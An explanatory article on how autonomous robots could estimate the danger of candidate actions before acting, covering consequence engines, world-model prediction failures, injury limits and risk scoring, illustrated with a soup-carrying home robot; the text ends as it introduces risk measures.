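# Robotic judgment as risk assessment: how autonomous systems could estimate the danger of actions before taking them

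## What it means for a robot to assess risk before it acts

Risk assessment in robotics means estimating how likely a robot is to cause harm and how bad that harm would be. Engineers normally do this before a machine goes on sale. Since the late 2000s, some researchers have proposed that an autonomous robot should repeat part of it while it runs. Before each action, the robot would compute the action's likely consequences, estimate the danger, and do something else if the danger is too great.

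Assessing risk before acting matters most for general-purpose robots in homes, streets and workplaces, which meet combinations of objects and people that their designers did not anticipate. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit et al., 2026) gives the examples of a robot handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old and a robot leaving a blanket on a space heater. Neither mistake involves a collision or too much force, the two dangers that robot safety research has mostly dealt with.

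### The terms, and a bowl of soup

Suppose a home robot is carrying a bowl of hot soup from the kitchen to the table. The direct path crosses a rug whose edge could catch a wheel. The path around the rug passes close to a child playing on the floor. The robot could also wait in the kitchen doorway until the child moves away. These are its candidate actions, the actions it is considering taking next.

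A hazard is a condition or event that can lead to harm, such as the heat of the soup, the raised edge of the rug, or the child jumping up at the wrong moment. A hazard does not always cause harm, and a bowl of hot soup can sit on a table without hurting anyone. Official definitions differ over what counts as harm. A machinery standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 1999) includes damage to property. The definitions in the European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), mention only injury and damage to health, although the law's stated aim extends to domestic animals and property "where appropriate". The wider definition is more useful for a household robot, because much of what it can damage is furniture.

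Severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened, and likelihood is how probable it is. When EU officials rate a category of machinery, they must consider, among other things, whether an injury is reversible, how many people it could affect and whether those people could avoid it. Risk combines likelihood with severity, in the simplest form by multiplying them. Scalding a child is far worse than staining a rug, but the robot may be far more likely to stumble on the rug than the child is to run into its path, so the robot has to consider both severity and likelihood to judge which route is riskier.

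Risk also depends on the period of time considered. Sotomi, Kodi and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, distinguish a hazardous state, in which nothing bad has happened yet, from a loss state, in which it has. They define the risk of loss as the likelihood that a hazardous state becomes a loss state within a limited time. They concede that nobody knows all the hazardous states, and propose adding a state to the list once it has led to a loss. Under that approach, a child could be scalded before the hazard was listed, which is a good reason to want prediction.

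*Online Risk Assessment for Safe Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Voos and Ertle, 2009) calls a robot safe if its risk stays below an accepted level at all times during operation, so a safe robot may still pose some risk. Risk estimates cannot determine what level people ought to accept, which is partly a moral question.

### The loop

Systems that assess risk before acting differ a great deal inside, but most of them run some version of the same loop.

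1. The robot's planner or control policy proposes several candidate actions.
2. A forward model, meaning anything that takes the present situation and an action and predicts what follows, works out where each candidate leads.
3. An evaluator scores each predicted outcome for harm.
4. A selection rule compares the candidates with one another and with a limit, usually weighing progress on the task too.
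5. The robot executes the chosen candidate or, if none is acceptable, takes a fallback action: it stops, retreats, replans or asks a person.

Then the loop starts again, because by now the child has moved.

In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), the candidates are action chunks, short runs of motor commands that the robot executes as one unit. A world model, which is a forward model learned from data, predicts the result of each chunk. Other parts of the network score that result for risk and progress and estimate the uncertainty. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) describes a robot policy that turns camera images and an instruction into half a second of motion. Running the policy with different random seeds gives different candidates, and the robot executes only half of the chosen chunk before choosing again. When every candidate looks unsafe, the system also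 tests two short fallback motions, such as lifting the arm, in its forward model. It uses one only if the model predicts fewer safety violations.

A robot also needs to assess the risk of its fallbacks, so waiting should be one of the candidate actions it compares. A robot that waits in the doorway with hot soup is still holding it at about the height of a child's head. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* that a robot that abandons a task while carrying a full container still has to steady the load or put it down.

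Many robots do not use this loop. Mainstream world-action models, which generate motions alongside predicted video, execute every chunk of motion without checking it, according to *WAtcher* (2026). A robot that does check can still misjudge the danger if its predictions are wrong. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes one such failure, in which the model loses track of an obstacle and predicts a clear path, the planner picks that path, and the error shows up too late for the robot to stop. Comparing candidate actions can make matters worse, because the planner tends to choose those for which the forward model predicts overly favorable outcomes.

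In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik wrote that an organism carrying a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives and react to situations before they arose. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later classified imaginary creatures by how they test possible actions. Darwinian creatures adapt only through natural selection. Skinnerian creatures learn by trying actions for real, if they survive the attempts. Popperian creatures first test actions in their heads and discard the bad ones. *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots* (2018) draws on both Craik and Dennett, and classifies a robot as an artificial Popperian creature if it has a "consequence engine", a simulator it uses to test its next actions.

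### Engineers, reflexes and the robot itself

A robot can be safe because its engineers anticipated the dangers, because it reacts quickly, or because it estimates the danger itself. Most proposals combine these three approaches, which fail in different ways.

The European Union's machinery law sets out the engineers' version of risk assessment. The manufacturer determines the limits of the machine, including its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse. It then identifies the hazards, estimates each risk from severity and probability, and decides whether the risk needs reducing. Where it does, the manufacturer should remove the hazard by design if possible, add protective measures if not, and, as a last step, warn the user about any remaining risk. For the soup robot, this might produce a lidded tray, a lower top speed when the robot is loaded, and a line in the manual about children.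 These measures apply whatever the robot's software later computes, but the engineers chose them without having seen this particular rug or child.

Reflexes work without predicting what will happen in a particular room. The 2018 paper on internal models lists the conventional ones: very low speed, flashing lights or alarms, and proximity sensors that bring the robot to a complete halt. It also observes that safety then depends largely on the intelligence of the people nearby, who have to notice the robot and get out of its way. A hard stop can also do damage, for example when the robot is holding a full bowl. EU law addresses this in general terms by requiring that an emergency stop create no additional risks. The stop must also back up other safeguards rather than replace them.

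Reflexes also respond only to what the sensor measures. Tsai and colleagues describe a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm can stay a safe distance from the pitcher and still drag it off the table by the cord.

Wardziński's *Safety assurance strategies for autonomous vehicles* (2008) gives an early description of how designers can let a vehicle assess the risk of its possible actions and select the safest, instead of identifying hazardous sequences of events in advance and building barriers against them. A robot that predicts can respond differently to a sleeping child and a running child, while a rule to stop near people treats both the same.

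A robot that assesses risk before acting takes longer to respond and depends on its own perception. The robot that Sotomi and colleagues built passed camera images through vision and language models and took between 2.5 and 25 seconds to raise an alert. A child can get into danger in less time than that. Even a robot with good judgment therefore still needs reflexes. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) says more generally that emergency protection has to operate on the robot itself, within the required response time.

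A robot's risk assessment can combine design-time and run-time work. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), a language model fills in a hazard table before the robot carries out a command. It checks the task, the environment and the user in turn for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards. These categories are adapted from ISO standards for personal-care robots and for machinery, so the table is close to an engineer's own worksheet, but the model completes a new one for every command. Fraunhofer's *The Story of Resilience, Part 4* describes systems for which engineers analyse several configurations in advance, together with the conditions under which each is valid, and the machine only chooses among them. A soup robot built this way might have a "hot liquid near people" mode, but it would do no risk analysis of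 its own.

### Why foresight might not be enough

Voos and Ertle made an early case for run-time risk assessment in robotics. They called measures taken during development passive and those that work during operation active. Passive measures cover only the hazards that somebody foresaw. But a robot's safety depends on the combined state of the robot, its surroundings and the people in them, and Voos and Ertle judged it nearly impossible to foresee all of those interactions. They concluded that engineers should still apply passive measures, but that these are "not sufficient".

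Their best example is a robot that fetches medicine in a yellow box. It can approach the patient slowly, touch nobody, and work without a fault, but still deliver the wrong yellow box. They call this deliberative risk because it comes from the robot's decision, and they distinguish it from the physical risk of a collision.

Ertle, Gamrad and colleagues, in *Action Planning for Autonomous Systems with respect to Safety Aspects* (2010), start from the view that designers need autonomy where they have difficulty foreseeing the situations a system will get into. If so, demanding a complete hazard analysis is self-defeating, because a robot whose environment engineers had analysed completely would not need autonomy. In their household example, a robot is told to put a plastic bowl beside the sink, and the flat top of the stove looks like an ideal place for it. If the stove is hot, the result may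 be toxic fumes or a fire, even though no component has failed and the robot may comply fully with its specification.

Their remedy was to give the robot a few general "safety principles", such as that plastic near strong heat is dangerous, and have it check them against the situations it predicts. That one principle covers both the bowl on the stove and the toy against the heater, though nobody wrote down either case. Any gain from the approach comes from covering such unlisted cases. Sixteen years later, Sinha and colleagues still call it infeasible to list the long tail of such common-sense constraints.

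The argument has two gaps. The first is that engineers can limit harm without listing situations. As Voos and Ertle note, certifiers already accepted small, weak industrial robots as safe because they cannot hit anyone hard. Similarly, a robot that never carries anything hot does not need to assess the risk of carrying hot soup. But Weiss and Trapp (2019), in *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems*, argue that established static methods would require such strict worst-case assumptions that nobody could develop autonomous systems at reasonable cost. For collisions, then, the case for assessing risk at run time is mainly that it allows robots to be more useful. The objection does not apply to the medicine example, because making a robot weak and slow does not stop it from choosing the wrong box.

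The other gap is that run-time assessment also depends on foresight, because somebody has to supply the principles and the robot has to recognise plastic and heat when it meets them. Ertle and colleagues name the completeness of the safety knowledge as a key problem, and accept that if completeness is out of reach, evidence of safety can only come from experience. Their demonstration was a simulated arcade game, and they assumed faultless components and a complete picture of the surroundings. The argument gives a good reason to want something that works at run time, but little reason to believe that a robot can do the job well.

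### The trouble with certifying a judgment

An inspector can measure whether a robot keeps to a speed limit, but a robot's judgment is harder to check because it has to be right in rooms that no inspector has visited. Rasmus Adler of the research institute Fraunhofer IESE wrote in *Assuring safety of autonomous systems in dynamic environments* (2020) that it was still unclear how to certify that an autonomous system will always understand its situation well enough to manage all risks.

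European law leans toward fixed limits. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its own risk assessment, and the machine may not change settings or rules, even while learning, where the change could lead to a hazardous situation. A machine whose behaviour evolves must stay within its defined task and movement space. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists safety components with self-evolving, machine-learned behaviour among the six categories that need assessment by a third party. The law also requires manufacturers to assess hazards from a machine's later evolution so far as these are foreseeable at the time of sale, which is the kind of foresight Voos and Ertle thought would run out. (It exempts some household appliances, so it may not reach every home robot.)

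Defenders of run-time assessment reply that it supplements fixed limits. Ertle and colleagues proposed it as a supplement, and some recent designs keep the two separate. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, a hard shield removes every candidate that breaks a fixed constraint, however well the learned model scored it, and the paper states that the learned model provides no safety guarantee. *Safe-ROS* (2025) surrounds unverified robot software with a formally verified supervisor, meaning one whose key properties have been mathematically proved. A certifier can then concentrate on the part that does not learn. For the soup robot, the fixed part might enforce a top speed and a minimum distance from people, while the learned part would choose between the rug and the doorway.

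This reply is convincing as long as the judgment can only add caution. A wrong estimate then leaves the robot roughly as safe as its limits alone would make it, provided that the fallback is no worse than the action it replaces. The reply is much less convincing once designers use the estimate to justify relaxing those limits. The cost argument from Weiss and Trapp encourages this, since it supports letting the robot move faster on the grounds that it will slow down for children. People's safety then depends on the estimate, so Adler's question applies again.

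Fixed limits can also miss dangers. *Physical AI* notes that wear, new payloads, repaired parts and updated software can all invalidate the assumptions behind a machine's original assessment. A limit also can't protect anything it leaves out. Tsai and colleagues use the example of a robot that carries a hot drink past a person or a dog. If the safety rule leaves out the dog, the robot can pass the check and still scald the dog. They warn that passing a safety check shows only that an action satisfied one representation, on particular evidence, at one moment.

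## Predicting what each possible action would lead to

A robot can reject a dangerous action only if its forward model predicts the danger. The simplest forward model is a line of arithmetic, such as adding a car's velocity to its position to find where it will be one step later. Engineers also build simulators that contain walls, sensors and other moving machines. The newest forward models are neural networks that learn from recordings of robots and predict what a robot's cameras would show after a series of motor commands. A hand-built model covers only the objects and effects programmed into it. A learned model can cover liquids and cloth, which are hard to program by hand, but it tends to predict the kinds of events in its recordings.

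### A simulator inside the robot

In *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, Christian Blum, Alan Winfield and Verena Hafner tested a consequence engine on a small wheeled robot that had to get down a corridor while five other robots drove around in it. Winfield had already used such engines in trials of simple "ethical" robots. The engine's core is Stage, an ordinary robotics simulator. The researchers gave it a copy of the arena and of all six robots, including the code the real robots ran.

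About twice a second, the engine loads each robot's current position and heading into the simulator, using data from a motion capture system that tracks reflective markers on the robots. Each candidate action is to drive to one point on a grid laid over the corridor, steering around anything the infrared sensors detect. For each candidate, the simulator plays out roughly ten seconds, with the smart robot heading for its point and the others driving about as usual. The simulated robots avoid the walls and one another, so the engine can predict that a robot turning away from a wall will end up in the smart robot's path.

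An evaluator then labels a candidate dangerous if another robot, rather than a wall, comes within 0.22 m of the smart robot at any moment of the simulated run. Each grid point also has a base value, which rises toward the goal and falls slightly away from the direct line. The engine subtracts a penalty from every dangerous candidate, typically 100 times the largest base value, and the robot takes the candidate with the highest resulting value.

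The penalty rules out dangerous actions whenever a safe one exists. If every candidate is dangerous, they all receive the same penalty, and the robot takes the one that best serves its task. The evaluator also doesn't distinguish a near miss from a head-on crash, which graded risk measures do.

Accounts differ on how many actions the robot considered. The paper gives a grid of 6 by 3 points, or 18 actions, where it defines them, and a grid of 6 by 5, or 30, where it works out the computing budget. Winfield's 2018 summary on the website Robohub gives 34. The measurements fit 18 best. To save time, the engine skipped points outside an "attention area" around the robot, leaving about half the grid on average. It ran an average of 9.1 simulations per step with real robots and 8.6 in the purely simulated runs, both close to half of 18. Some of those simulations were re-runs of dangerous actions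 with a shorter look-ahead, so the robot may have compared slightly fewer than nine different actions at a time.

### The corridor experiment

The smart robot had to travel two metres at no more than 0.1 m per second. For comparison, a purely reactive robot drove straight at the goal and swerved only when its infrared sensors detected something a few centimetres away. Each pair of runs began from the same random arrangement of robots. Each controller ran 54 times on real robots and 88 times in simulation.

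| Average per run | Real, reactive | Real, with engine | Simulated, reactive | Simulated, with engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time in danger | 25.2% | 2.0% | 22.3% | 0.3% |
| Time to reach the goal | 19.6 s | 31.6 s | 25.3 s | 35.8 s |
| Distance driven | 1.93 m | 2.65 m | 1.93 m | 2.45 m |

With real robots, the engine cut the share of time spent in danger from 25% to 2%, but the robot took 61% longer and drove 37% farther. Even with the longer trip, it spent well under a second of a typical run in danger, compared with about five seconds for the reactive robot. Winfield summarizes the result as a fall from about 20% to zero, which fits the simulated runs better than the real ones.

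The comparison favors the engine, though. "In danger" means that another robot was within 0.22 m, and the reactive robot generally avoided actual collisions too. That distance was close to the largest at which the smart robot could still fit between the others, and the reactive robot's time in danger rises with the chosen distance. Blum and colleagues also deliberately set it well beyond the range of the infrared sensors, so the reactive robot could not detect most of the danger it was scored on. The engine, meanwhile, received exact positions from the motion capture system. Some of the improvement therefore comes from better sensing, but we can't tell how much from this experiment. A reactive robot with the same position data would have been a fairer comparison.

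The difference between the simulated and real runs may be the most useful result for anyone planning to build such a robot. In the simulated runs, the same simulator produced both the world and the engine's predictions, and the robot spent 0.3% of its time in danger. With real robots the figure was about six times higher, even though the engine had the other robots' actual code and near-perfect tracking. The paper describes those robots as stand-ins for people absorbed in their smartphones, but an engine predicting real pedestrians would have no such code to run.

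### People who may or may not have noticed

The child on the kitchen floor might stay put, crawl toward a toy or jump up and run. A single predicted path would often be wrong, so models of people usually assign probabilities to several. Those probabilities depend partly on what the robot does, because people react to it.

*Toward Safe and Efficient Human–Robot Interaction via Behavior-Driven Danger Signaling* (Hosseinzadeh, Sinopoli and Bobick, 2021) combines these ideas in a simulated encounter between a self-driving car and a pedestrian crossing the road. The car can stop, go at half speed or go at full speed. The pedestrian can stand still, or walk or run in either direction. The car's model gives each of the pedestrian's moves a penalty of G + βS. G is lower for moves that get the pedestrian across the road at a walk, and S is higher the closer the pedestrian is to the car. β, the "danger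 awareness coefficient", is 1 if the pedestrian has noticed the danger and acts on it, and 0 if not.

The model assigns each deliberate move a probability proportional to exp(−γ(G + βS)). With γ set at 1,000, nearly all of that probability goes to the move with the lowest G + βS. The model assigns 10% to random behaviour, split equally among the five possible moves.

Starting from the pedestrian's current position, the model calculates how likely the person is to be in each grid square over the next five steps. It does this for both values of β and weights the results by the probability the car assigns to each value. Because S depends on where the car will be, each plan for the car produces its own forecast of the pedestrian. If the car keeps coming, the forecast may show an alert person turning back. The car then picks the most efficient plan that keeps the probability of a collision at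 or below 10% at every step. That limit is illustrative and would be far too high on a real street.

The car starts with a 50% estimate that the pedestrian has noticed it and updates that estimate by Bayes' rule after each of the pedestrian's moves. Suppose the pedestrian turns back at a point where an unaware person would have walked on. With the settings above, the model gives that move a probability of about 0.92 for an aware person and 0.02 for an unaware one, so the estimate rises from 50% to about 98%. While the car is still far away, aware and unaware people both just walk, so the car can't tell them apart by their movements. It therefore turns on its high beams when the collision limit starts to affect its plan, and watches for a reaction.

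In the simulations, the car came to a full stop for a pedestrian who ignored it. When its lights alerted a pedestrian who had not noticed it, the pedestrian ran back and the car continued without stopping. A pedestrian who badly misjudged the car's position reacted so late that running on across the road was the better way to escape. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues point out that a child who does not recognise the danger behaves like an adult who has not seen the car. A soup robot would therefore learn little about a toddler by flashing a light.

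These simulated pedestrians chose their moves by minimising the same costs that the car's model used, so the model was bound to be largely right about them. Real people turn back for other reasons, such as a dropped glove, and the model would also treat this as strong evidence of awareness. Mistaking an unaware person for an aware one is the more dangerous error, because the car then relies on the person to move.

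### Models that predict pictures

One reason to learn the forward model from data is that writing a separate model for every object in a kitchen would take too much work. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) covers several kinds of learned world model, including video generators that respond to a robot's actions and models that predict a scene in three dimensions. Some models don't predict images, such as V-JEPA 2-AC, which *Foresight* (2026) uses to predict how a compressed internal description of the scene will change with the robot's actions. *WAtcher* makes its predictions with the video model inside the robot's own control policy.

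*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) provides the best evidence that such predictions can reveal danger. The team adapted Veo 2, a video generator, to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would see, given images from those cameras and a sequence of planned arm positions. It used these videos to compare eight versions of a control policy, and checked the predictions in more than 1,600 real trials. In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the versions accurately but underestimated their success rates.

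The team then used an image editor to add hazards to pictures of the robot's table. In one scene, someone tells the robot to grab a red block quickly while a human hand is nearby, and the predicted video showed the gripper touching the hand. In another, it showed the robot closing a laptop without first removing a pair of scissors. When the team rebuilt these scenes with props, the real robot did the same things. This is impressive because no one had to put a hand at risk to discover the problem. But the paper presents these cases as examples and doesn't report how often the simulator missed dangerous behaviour. In both cases, the danger could also be predicted mainly from where the arm went. The team lists contact with small objects as a weakness and shows a video in which an object appears from nowhere.

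Predicting what happens to an object after a bad grasp is harder. *Beyond the Happy Path* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2026) tested five pretrained world models on simulated grasps, many of them off-centre, tilted or badly timed. It compared them with a trivial predictor that copies the first image, as if nothing moved. The best model had only 10.4% less error than the trivial predictor in predicting the object's motion, and two models had more. The models predicted the gripper better. Cosmos3 Nano had 38% less error than the trivial predictor for the gripper but only 3% less for the object. A model like that might correctly show the soup robot's hand knocking the bowl but fail to show the bowl tipping over.

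World models also tend to predict success where the robot would fail. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) altered successful robot actions so that they should fail, for example by weakening the grip or releasing the object too soon. An automated judge, which agreed with human raters more than 85% of the time, then checked whether the predicted videos showed the failure. Across 12 model configurations, the videos showed between 12.8% and 87.2% of the failures. The six configurations that take raw motor commands, the kind of input a robot would need to check its own next movement, scored between 12.8% and 48.7%. For the smaller version of one model, DreamDojo, extra training on successful demonstrations raised the completion score on normal tasks from 14 to 92 but cut the share of failures shown from 48.7% to 23.1%.

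*MiraBench* relies on its altered actions failing as intended. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead used actions that had failed on a real robot arm. They trained a world model on successful demonstrations of the arm moving a cup, then had it predict the outcomes of 71 failed actions. For 65 of them, the predicted outcome was closer to a recorded success than to the recorded failure. This measure overstates the problem somewhat. In a separate check of 15 failing actions, it classed 13 predictions as successes, while human raters classed 8 as successes. Even 8 wrong predictions out of 15 is far too many for a model meant to warn of failure.

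Xu and colleagues give a mathematical reason why this can happen. If the training data contain only one action for each situation, a predictor that ignores the action can fit the data just as well as one that uses it. Suppose every recording of a robot carrying a bowl ends with the bowl upright on the table. A model could then learn to predict that outcome whatever the robot does with its arm. The proof shows only that the data allow this shortcut, not that a particular network learns it.

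Adding failures to the training data improves some predictions, but not all. On the real robot arm, it let Xu and colleagues cut the number of failing actions with success-like predictions from 27 of 30 to 10 of 30. In one set of simulated tasks, the share of failures that the model rated as likely successes fell from 80% to 30%, but the share of successful actions it wrongly rated as failures rose from 31% to 38%. In another set, which had no added failures of its own, the model rated almost everything a failure both before and after the change. Using a model trained with added failures to choose the best of several candidate actions brought no statistically established benefit. For a robot that compares actions before moving, this is the most important result.

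Zhao and colleagues found something similar with simulated failures. Their training reduced Cosmos3 Nano's error on object motion by 28%, and by 35% for objects it had not seen in that training, but raised DreamDojo's error by about a fifth. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) reports more optimistic results, with its world model clearly distinguishing successful from failing actions in most of its sample videos, but its developers chose those videos. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) attributes the weakness of current models largely to the limited amount and range of good robot data.

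Nearly all of this evidence concerns failed tasks, such as a dropped cup, and very little concerns injuries. A model that cannot predict a dropped cup is unlikely to predict the scald that follows, but these tests do not measure whether a model that predicts the drop would also predict the scald.

### Where prediction breaks down

Roboticists call the difference between a simulator and the world it represents the reality gap. Blum and colleagues measured theirs by letting six robots drive for 489 seconds and comparing the predicted paths with the real ones. The error grew steadily as the simulator predicted further ahead, even as a proportion of the distance driven. They traced most of the error to the motion capture system, whose coordinates they had accidentally misaligned by about three degrees. In a kitchen, three degrees amounts to 21 cm over four metres, enough for a robot to hit a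 child it was predicted to pass safely. Faults in the simulator also caused robots to get stuck on walls or, more rarely, on each other in 10–20% of the purely simulated experiments, and the researchers left those runs out of the analysis.

A model can also be wrong because the world has changed since its training. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on 1,500 simulated drives and then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as before. A common safeguard is to train several predictors and treat disagreement among them as a warning. In this test, their predictions still agreed even though they were all wrong, and a car that relied on this safeguard hit an obstacle.

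Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the sensors then show. Their system considers a range of possible next states and judges the action by the worst of them. The range starts wide because the system has no record of errors yet. It tends to widen after an error that exceeds it and can shrink after smaller ones. In the slippery area, the method made the car steer away in time. But it depends on errors appearing before the danger does. A wheel that begins to slip gives some warning, but the edge of a rug may catch it without any. *Towards Safe World Models* notes that observing damage does not undo it. The method's statistical guarantee also covers only how often prediction errors exceed the range, so it does not limit the number of collisions.

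Longer predictions tend to be less reliable. *HaWMPO* (2026) describes how errors accumulate when a world model builds a long prediction in stages, and trains a second network to estimate how reliable each eight-frame piece is. The corridor robot kept its look-ahead between 7.5 and 15 seconds. It lengthened the look-ahead by half after a safe prediction, and shortened it by a fifth and tried again after a dangerous one. Looking further ahead might have stopped the robot from moving at all, because almost any action eventually brings it close to somebody. But short predictions miss dangers that develop slowly. The Veo simulator's episodes last eight seconds, and a blanket on a space heater could take much longer to catch fire.

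A robot can also change its destination on the way, which gives it many more possible futures to check. With 18 choices every half second, there are about 10²⁵ possible sequences of choices over ten seconds. The corridor robot's computer had time for about 30 simulations of that length per decision. Blum and colleagues therefore assumed that the robot would keep the same destination throughout each simulation. This assumption can make a good plan look dangerous, such as driving toward a gap and pausing there until it opens. They list the problem as unsolved and warn that their version will not scale well to robots with more complex behaviour.

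The last problem is that a model may leave things out altogether. The corridor simulator included only robots that were inside the attention area and tracked by the motion capture system. If someone had put a chair in the corridor, the simulated robots would have driven straight through it. Running more simulations would not have helped, because none of them would have included the chair. In the example from Tsai and colleagues, a forward model that represented the lamp and the pitcher but not the lamp cord caught around the pitcher would have the same problem.

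## Measuring danger so that actions can be compared

Even with perfect predictions, the soup robot would need a common scale to compare a stained rug with a scalded child. Research on how much force hurts people and how injuries depend on speed can help it estimate severity. But measurements can't determine how much weight to give a rare disaster against a frequent nuisance, and several sensible rules for setting that weight rank the soup robot's routes in opposite orders.

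### How bad an injury would be

The most detailed severity limits apply to collaborative robots, industrial machines that work close to people. One method in ISO/TS 15066, the ISO specification for these robots, allows a robot to touch people if the force and pressure stay below set limits. If a forward model can predict contact forces, an evaluator can compare the predictions with these limits.

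Most of the ISO limits, however, were preliminary and came from unverified data in a literature survey, according to *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022). Their study tested 112 people to produce better limits for impacts and pinching. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* found that pain began below the ISO limits and reached the most people could bear above them. Very few of those who reached that point had even minor bruises. Like ISO, this second study uses the third quartile of people's thresholds as the representative value. Three-quarters of the people tested had a threshold at or below that value, so a robot that pushes up to such a limit for the onset of pain would cause most of them some pain.

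The available limits also cover only some parts of the body and some kinds of contact. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* reports that researchers have published pain thresholds for about 29 small areas of the body, and its own trial tested only two of them. The limits from Behrens and colleagues cover blunt and semi-sharp surfaces, but a robot holding a kitchen knife or a bowl of hot soup can seriously injure someone without pushing hard.

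For vehicles, researchers use crash records to estimate how the chance of a given injury rises with speed. Koh, Hitosugi and colleagues (2021), in *Factors Influencing Fatalities or Severe Injuries to Pedestrians Lying on the Road*, studied 2,452 people hit by vehicles while lying on roads in Japan. They used logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of death. A collision at 10–20 km/h multiplied the odds by about 32 compared with the baseline speed. If 1% of people died at the baseline speed, 32 times the odds would mean that about 24% died, rather than 32%.

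The sample consists of 797 deaths, 784 severe injuries and 871 mild ones. These account for all 2,452 cases, so the sample includes nobody who escaped unhurt. A robot that applied the results to every possible collision would overestimate the danger.

Schmucker, Beirau and colleagues (2010), in *Real-world car-to-pedestrian-crash data from an urban centre*, studied only 37 pedestrians, but recorded their injuries in more detail. The mean collision speed was just under 50 km/h, and 24% of the pedestrians died. The study used two standard medical scales. The Abbreviated Injury Scale rates each injury from 1, minor, to 6, currently untreatable. The Injury Severity Score is the sum of the squares of the worst ratings in the three most badly injured parts of the body. One injury rated 5 scores 25, while two injuries rated 3 in different parts of the body score 18. Squaring the ratings builds in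 a judgement about how to weigh one grave injury against several moderate ones.

Neither data set is much use to a home robot, which moves slowly and endangers people mainly through what it carries. Designers often fall back on rough grades. Sotomi and colleagues' patrol robot treats firearms and fights as high-level hazards and spills and obstructions as medium ones, and each type of hazard triggers a set response, such as a siren or a new path. Designers can use such grades to choose a response to one hazard, but not to compare a 1% chance of a high-level harm with a 20% chance of a medium one, because nobody has specified how many medium harms are as bad as one high-level harm.

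### Scoring a whole scene

*Risk Estimation in Robotics and the Impact of Human Behaviour* (Dupre and Argyriou, 2017) describes a numerical score for the danger in a room. The robot measures several "risk elements", such as the temperature, shape, material and position of objects. It multiplies each element by a weight between 0 and 1 and adds the results. The weights sum to 1, and designers can change them to suit the setting. For example, a container of liquid at the edge of a table matters more in a chemistry laboratory than in a living room, and a knife on a worktop matters more when a child is running around.

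One element estimates whether anyone is likely to come into contact with a hazard. The system divides the floor plan into squares, simulates people walking between doors, chairs and other likely destinations, and counts how often they enter each square. It also records how well they would see each square along the way. A square gets a high score if people often walk through it and rarely get a good view of it.

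This method's weakness is that it adds scores that should be multiplied. Dupre and Argyriou point out that a beaker of boiling acid is far less risky in a place nobody visits than in a busy train station. In a weighted sum, the beaker keeps its full temperature score wherever it stands, and the absence of people only removes the contact score. Averaging can also hide a serious danger. With four equally weighted elements, a scene that scores 1 for temperature and 0 for everything else gets 0.25, so it ranks as less dangerous than a scene that scores 0.3 on all four.

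### A planner that multiplies severity by probability

The 2010 planner from Ertle and colleagues uses a database of object attributes, such as "plastic" for a bowl and "extreme heat" for a stove, to match predicted situations to its safety principles. Each principle has a formula that calculates risk as severity times probability. Both range from 0 to 1, and a severity of 1 is the worst possible accident. Where the risk depends on something like distance or temperature, designers can fit the formula to values they already know to be harmless or extreme.

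The principles are deliberately too broad. Plastic near heat isn't always dangerous, but the robot avoids the combination unless someone has added an exception.

A harmless situation can still be one mistake away from an accident, so the planner computes how close each situation is to danger. It builds a transition matrix, a table giving the probability of moving from each situation to every other one if the robot picked randomly among its allowed actions. Raising this matrix to the power n gives the probabilities after n random actions. Multiplying those by the risk of each situation gives the expected risk after n mistakes. If a robot has three allowed actions and one is fatal, the risk after one mistake is 1/3, or 33%. If one of three actions in an earlier situation leads to this one, the risk there after two mistakes is 1/3 × 1/3, or 11%.

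The planner then uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding paths through a network, to find the route to the goal with the lowest total weight. Each step's weight is 1 plus the risk, in percent, of the situation it leads to.

Ertle and colleagues tested this on an arcade game in which the player must reach an exit without touching acid or a monster. In a simplified version without the monster, the shortest route ran right beside the acid. The planner chose a nine-step route instead. This route carried no risk from a single mistake, but after two mistakes the risk reached 11.1% at an unavoidable bottleneck. The route's total penalty was 37, with 9 for the steps and about 28 for the risk.

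Adding the monster and an emerald to collect increased the number of situations from 23 to 816. When the planner allowed for one mistake, it found a risk-free route of 30 steps that included the emerald. When it allowed for two mistakes, the route grew to 42 steps because the player waited for the monster to reach the far corner before passing. Even with this wait, the risk reached 37.5% at one point.

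The 37.5% is the chance that the player would die if they made two random moves at that point, so it measures how dangerous mistakes are there. A player who follows the plan exactly will survive, because the game is predictable and the plan avoids every fatal square. A soup robot could use a similar measure to avoid places where one slip would scald somebody. But real robots seldom fail by choosing random actions. They are more likely to misjudge where the child is, and the matrix doesn't represent that kind of error.

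The cost formula also gives one extra step the same weight as one percentage point of risk. Ertle and colleagues call this very safety-oriented, which is fair for the game. If the percentages were real chances of a fatal accident, a home robot using the formula would accept an extra 1% chance of killing someone to save two steps.

The formula also adds up the risks along the route. In *Robot Motion Risk Reasoning Framework*, Xiao (2019) objects that earlier work on robot motion assumed, without good support, that risks can be added and that risk depends only on the robot's present situation. The transition matrix also relies on the second assumption.

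### Five ways to sum up the possible losses

Multiplying severity by probability treats a 10% chance of losing 10 the same as a 0.1% chance of losing 1,000. Deciding whether to treat them alike means choosing a risk measure, a rule that turns a spread of possible losses into one number. Four measures and one related limit are common in robotics.

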